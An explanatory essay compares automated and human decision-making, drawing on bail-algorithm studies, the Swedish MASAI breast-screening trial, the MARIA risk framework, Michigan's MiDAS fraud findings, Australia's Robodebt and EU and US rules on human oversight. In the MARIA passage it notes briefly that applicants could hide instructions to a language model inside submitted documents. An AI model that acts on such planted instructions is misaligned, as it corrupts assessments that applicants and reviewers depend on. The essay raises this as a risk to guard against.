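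Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared formulas with experts across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63, the experts in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. Experienced experts did no better against it than beginners. In most of the studies, the correct answer came from later events, such as a relapse or a new conviction, or from a more thorough diagnosis.

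A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and its weights have been fitted to known outcomes. Experts' judgments vary from day to day, and experts often never learn how their cases ended. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that the eight exceptions arose partly by chance and partly because the experts had more information than the formula.

### Who should decide on bail?

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on several years of New York City arrests to predict which defendants would miss their court date if released. They then simulated letting the program choose whom to detain. It would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

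Court records showed the outcomes for defendants who were released. Defendants kept in jail had no such outcomes (the selective labels problem), so the researchers estimated them from similar defendants whom other judges had released. The size of the gain therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

That study compared the program with court judges working alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate what the algorithm would have achieved without overrides.

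Suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a risk score of 6 or less. When court judges release 80% of this group, 12% of those released commit misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). When they release 90%, the rate is 13%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated rate of 14% if the algorithm had released the whole group. If a judge releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would, but 17% of those released commit misconduct, overriding the algorithm has made things worse.

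In the real data, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the court judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which of its recommendations to override. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, had similar experience and politics to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

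Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar files, so the difference between the groups seems to come from information outside the file. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which means they were adding something useful, while the other judges did worse than theirs. For example, after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, the less skilled judges detained more low-risk defendants unconnected to that case.

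Extending the line beyond the observed release rates is the weakest step. The researchers also tried a more cautious method that extends it only to the most lenient court judge and calculates bounds for everyone else, and got similar results. At least in that city, this is strong evidence against letting everyone override, and also some evidence against letting no one do so. But an organisation without outcome data couldn't tell the two groups apart, because their overrides look the same until someone learns what the defendants did.

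### The Swedish breast-screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

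The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson) reported that result in January 2026. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez describes.

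| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44.2% fewer readings to do. Few automation studies report a better result on both accuracy and cost.

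The trial established the truth in two ways. Women whose scans looked suspicious had further tests, and for the rest the researchers waited to see who developed cancer. Sensitivity here is therefore the share of *known* cancers that screening found:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers that screening found per 1,000 women, because interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have grown slowly enough for the next screening to catch, and some might never have harmed the woman, but the formula counts all of them in the AI's favour. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

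The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% is too confident. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result rules out a larger one. We can therefore be fairly sure that the AI-supported readings did not lead to many more interval cancers, but not that they led to fewer.

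In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the results support replacing the second reader with AI for most women, but not letting AI decide alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI reading alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04).

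Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets the researchers had set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. A wrong yes from such a system sends the patient to an eye specialist unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than a mistaken fraud finding or missile launch.

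### Comparing a new system with present practice when neither can be scored

Few organisations can wait two years to see which verdicts were wrong, and some could wait forever. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can score either. MARIA stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth. The quantity of interest is

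Marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the present process

The framework replaces accuracy with three kinds of measurement. Predictability covers whether a system gives the same answer to a repeated or reworded case, and whether it becomes less certain as cases become more ambiguous. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers. Interaction dominance is measured through games in which the two systems try, for example, to change each other's mind or predict each other's next move. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither ranks above the other, the evaluator calls them incomparable and looks for further tests.

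In the paper's case study, an organisation has two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than, say, one point. The organisation wanted to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. The model gave stable scores when the researchers ran each application ten times, although it was slightly more sensitive than people to rewording. It agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and its scores may have favoured large suppliers. Using a model also created a new risk, because an applicant could hide instructions to it in a document. The study covers only the first two of the framework's four phases, so it doesn't establish whether the new arrangement is riskier overall.

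Completing the other phases wouldn't establish accuracy either. A reviewer that scores every application 3 is perfectly predictable, even when the score is wrong. A model rated on its agreement with human reviewers does better by copying their mistakes than by correcting them. If the two human reviewers routinely undervalue small firms, a fairer model will look less reliable. The case study also assumes that the current process has a tolerable level of risk, which is often disputed. Capability is ambiguous too, because the framework treats it as both a benefit and a sign of greater potential for harm.

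MARIA is more useful for finding where the two systems differ. It advises organisations to save scarce expert checks for critical cases on which people and the AI disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts there is a further reason to look at disagreements, since cases on which the two systems agree can't affect which one makes fewer errors. If they disagree on D cases and the new system is right in a share w of them, then

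Errors avoided by the new system = D × (2w − 1)

Suppose an old and a new system disagree on 400 of 10,000 cases, experts check a random 100 of the 400, and the new system is right in 70. The new system then makes about 160 fewer errors than the old one, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 230. The organisation needs only 100 checks to learn that the new system is better, but it still doesn't know that system's error rate, because both systems may be wrong in many of the cases where they agree. If experts can't establish the truth for the 100 cases, the comparison fails as well.

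### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect and penalise fraudulent benefit claims. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

By mid-2015 MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That figure covers only the reviewed fraud findings, which may not have been typical, so it isn't the system's error rate on all claims. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* in IEEE Spectrum (2018) reports that after a fuller review, the agency put the figure at 85% for findings the computer made alone and 44% for those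 in which staff had some part. The staff may have handled clearer cases, so we can't credit them with the whole difference.

Errors this common are easy to find. If 93% of all flags were wrong, a check of ten chosen at random would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least seven mistakes.

The Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two of the people accused. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 in benefits, penalties and interest. He appealed on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted, found that he had been entitled to the benefits and declared its earlier findings void.

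Teddy Broe did not appeal at first because the agency had sent its messages to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency assessed more than $8,000 against him and took his tax refunds. It initially rejected his appeal as late, then reversed its finding and repaid him. The court ruled that people like Broe could sue the state for damages, but did not decide whether the agency had violated their rights.

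Broe's experience shows how a fault can stay hidden. People can't contest an accusation they don't see, and the agency may take their silence for guilt. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices inadequate in 2014. When people did appeal, the fraud finding survived only 8% of the time. Appeals aren't a random sample, since people with strong cases may be more likely to bring one, but a rate this low still shows that something is wrong.

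The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people was approved in January 2024.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI at all, only arithmetic on tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

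1. The program took a person's pay for the year from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to show that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person didn't show this, the government demanded repayment of benefits for that fortnight.

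Suppose someone was unemployed from July to December and then earned $26,000 between January and June. They correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The program averages their earnings over the year to $1,000 a fortnight, so it wrongly calculates $13,000 of unreported income. The method gives the right answer only for people whose pay is steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Some debts went back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips that were several years old.

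The scheme began in 2015. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each. The program applied the same mistake to everyone whose records it compared, whereas a careless official might have repeated it only in their own files. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the results were often inaccurate and that the method did not comply with social security law.

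People inside and outside the government had noticed the problem much earlier. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. The 2015 proposal to ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

The tribunal that heard benefit appeals came closest to an independent check, because it looked at each case afresh and could accept evidence that the original decision-maker had never seen. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript published by the Department of Social Services, a minister says the royal commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected the use of averaging. But each ruling changed only the debt under appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither department involved had a system for reviewing the tribunal's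 decisions and learning from them.

The government could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was mistaken. The Canberra Times reports that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The government didn't appeal, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing that they could win.

Another outside check failed because an inspector who depends on the inspected department for evidence isn't independent, however impartial. The government paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, examined it. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme continued until shortly after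 September 2019, when the government's chief legal adviser found that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

### The case for the more accurate decider

Grove and Meehl argued that when two methods predict the same thing, using the less accurate one is unethical as well as irrational. If a program finds more cancers than a second radiologist, then keeping the radiologist for reassurance harms some patients. On this view, a mistake does the same harm whether a human or a program makes it. Adding a human reviewer does not ensure a correct decision, since reviewers overturn correct verdicts and often accept wrong ones through automation bias.

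People who want a human to decide usually cite accountability, context or the danger of mass error. The evidence supports these three arguments to different degrees, so each needs its own answer.

A patient can complain about a named doctor, but when a program decides, Sánchez notes, responsibility is spread among its developers, the organisation that bought it and the people who use it. A named official who approves hundreds of verdicts a day takes the blame without much control over them. Someone can instead be held responsible for the decision to use the program and for its error rates. Robodebt suggests this is possible but slow. In 2026 the commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in 2015 and 2017, but it had too little admissible evidence to recommend prosecuting either.

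In Meehl's example of missing context, a formula may predict with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Everyone accepts this in principle, but people disagree about how often those who think they have spotted such an exception are right. In the bail study, nine out of ten judges were not right often enough to justify overriding the algorithm.

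The danger of mass error is a stronger argument, and average accuracy can conceal it. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases a year and err independently in 5%. They make about 5,000 mistakes, and hardly ever more than 5,200. A program normally errs in 1% of cases, but in one year out of 50 a fault makes it wrong in 60%. Its long-run average is

0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 60,000 = 2,180 mistakes a year

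That is less than half the officials' total. But in the bad year 60,000 people receive a wrong decision, and the appeal system, built for a few thousand, probably stops working when they need it. The program is the better choice for someone who cares only about the average, but someone who fears the bad year might reasonably choose the officials. Officials aren't fully independent either, because a mistaken instruction can mislead all of them at once, and people designed the averaging rule that Robodebt used.

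Some people also hold that a human should make certain decisions, such as whether to kill or imprison someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This objection is about what we owe the person affected, so lower error rates can't refute it. It also gives no reason to think the human is more accurate.

### Conditions that both sides can test

When that objection doesn't apply to a decision, the two camps could agree on what would justify automated adjudication. Five conditions follow from the evidence above.

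Before trusting an automated verdict over a human's, the organisation should have measured the error rates of both on the same kind of case, counting misses and false alarms separately. An accuracy figure from another hospital, or from the exam questions developers often use, isn't enough. Measuring the miss rate is hard when the condition is rare, because it takes many positive cases to show that the rate is low. By the rule of three, even if there are no misses in n positive cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

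An automated verdict should be trusted over a human's only if the human has no extra information that they use well. An organisation can test this by letting reviewers record the verdict they would have given and later checking who was right when they disagreed with the machine. If some reviewers are usually right when they disagree, they should keep the power to override the machine until it has access to what they know.

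An affected person needs a *workable appeal*, with a notice they actually receive, reasons specific enough to answer and a decision-maker who has the authority to look at the case afresh. Enforcement should wait until the appeal is over. The people who maintain the program also need to hear about successful appeals, but the 424 rulings against Robodebt never reached them. Appeals mostly reveal false alarms, however, because people rarely appeal against a verdict in their favour.

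The *damage from a common fault* must have a limit, which depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. The program above handles about 400 cases each working day. If auditors check ten of them at random each day, the fault that makes 60% of decisions wrong would produce about six errors in the first day's audit. The organisation could then stop the program after about 240 wrong decisions instead of 60,000. A fault that raises the error rate from 1% to 5% would take longer to recognise. After ten days, the auditors would expect to have found five errors instead of one, and the program would have made about 200 wrong decisions.

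Continued auditing is needed to enforce that limit. The audit has to use evidence that didn't come from the program, and the organisation must be able to reverse wrong decisions. If there is a new version of the model or the people it assesses change, the organisation has to start the measurements again.

The table applies these conditions to three of the examples.

| Condition | Breast screening with AI sharing out the work | Michigan's fraud findings | Missile warning |
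|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates measured on the same kind of case | Yes, in a randomised trial | Only after thousands of findings | No, because there has been no massed attack |
| No useful extra human information | Not shown, since a radiologist read every scan | Unlikely, since claimants could explain their records | Unlikely, since commanders may know the political situation |
| Workable appeal | Partly, since a woman with symptoms can see a doctor | No, many notices were inadequate | No, a launch is final |
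| Limited damage from a common fault | Partly, through the radiologist | No | No |
| Continued auditing | Possible, by tracking interval cancers | Too late to prevent mass error | Only with simulated attacks |

A machine that fails one condition may still be better than the people it would replace, or than nothing. A remote clinic with no eye specialist has to compare the machine with no screening at all. But where the machine would replace people, a failed condition shows what the organisation should fix or find out first.

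### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, however accurate the systems are. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to decide each case.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, therefore largely doesn't cover fraud detection or military use, two of the most common settings for unverifiable verdicts.

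The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't require a different kind of evidence, such as a fingerprint, so both people will probably look at the same two photographs, and a close resemblance can mislead them both. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can do the most harm, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

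These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including biometric identification and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

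The word "solely" could have let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an official who approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission asked for a clear path to review and for departments to tell the public when they automate decisions. These measures directly address the hidden appeals and would apply whether or not a program uses AI.

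### Weapons and human control

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a "human in the loop" to approve each shot. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defences that people supervise. These include systems that protect crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks, when a person has the least time to check.

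The commitment is firmer for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. This covers the warning given to the president as well as the final order. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

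The statements from November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, are broader and less definite. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

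None of these commitments specify what evidence the person must have, so an officer who sees only the machine's verdict and has three minutes to act on it still counts as a human in control of the decision.
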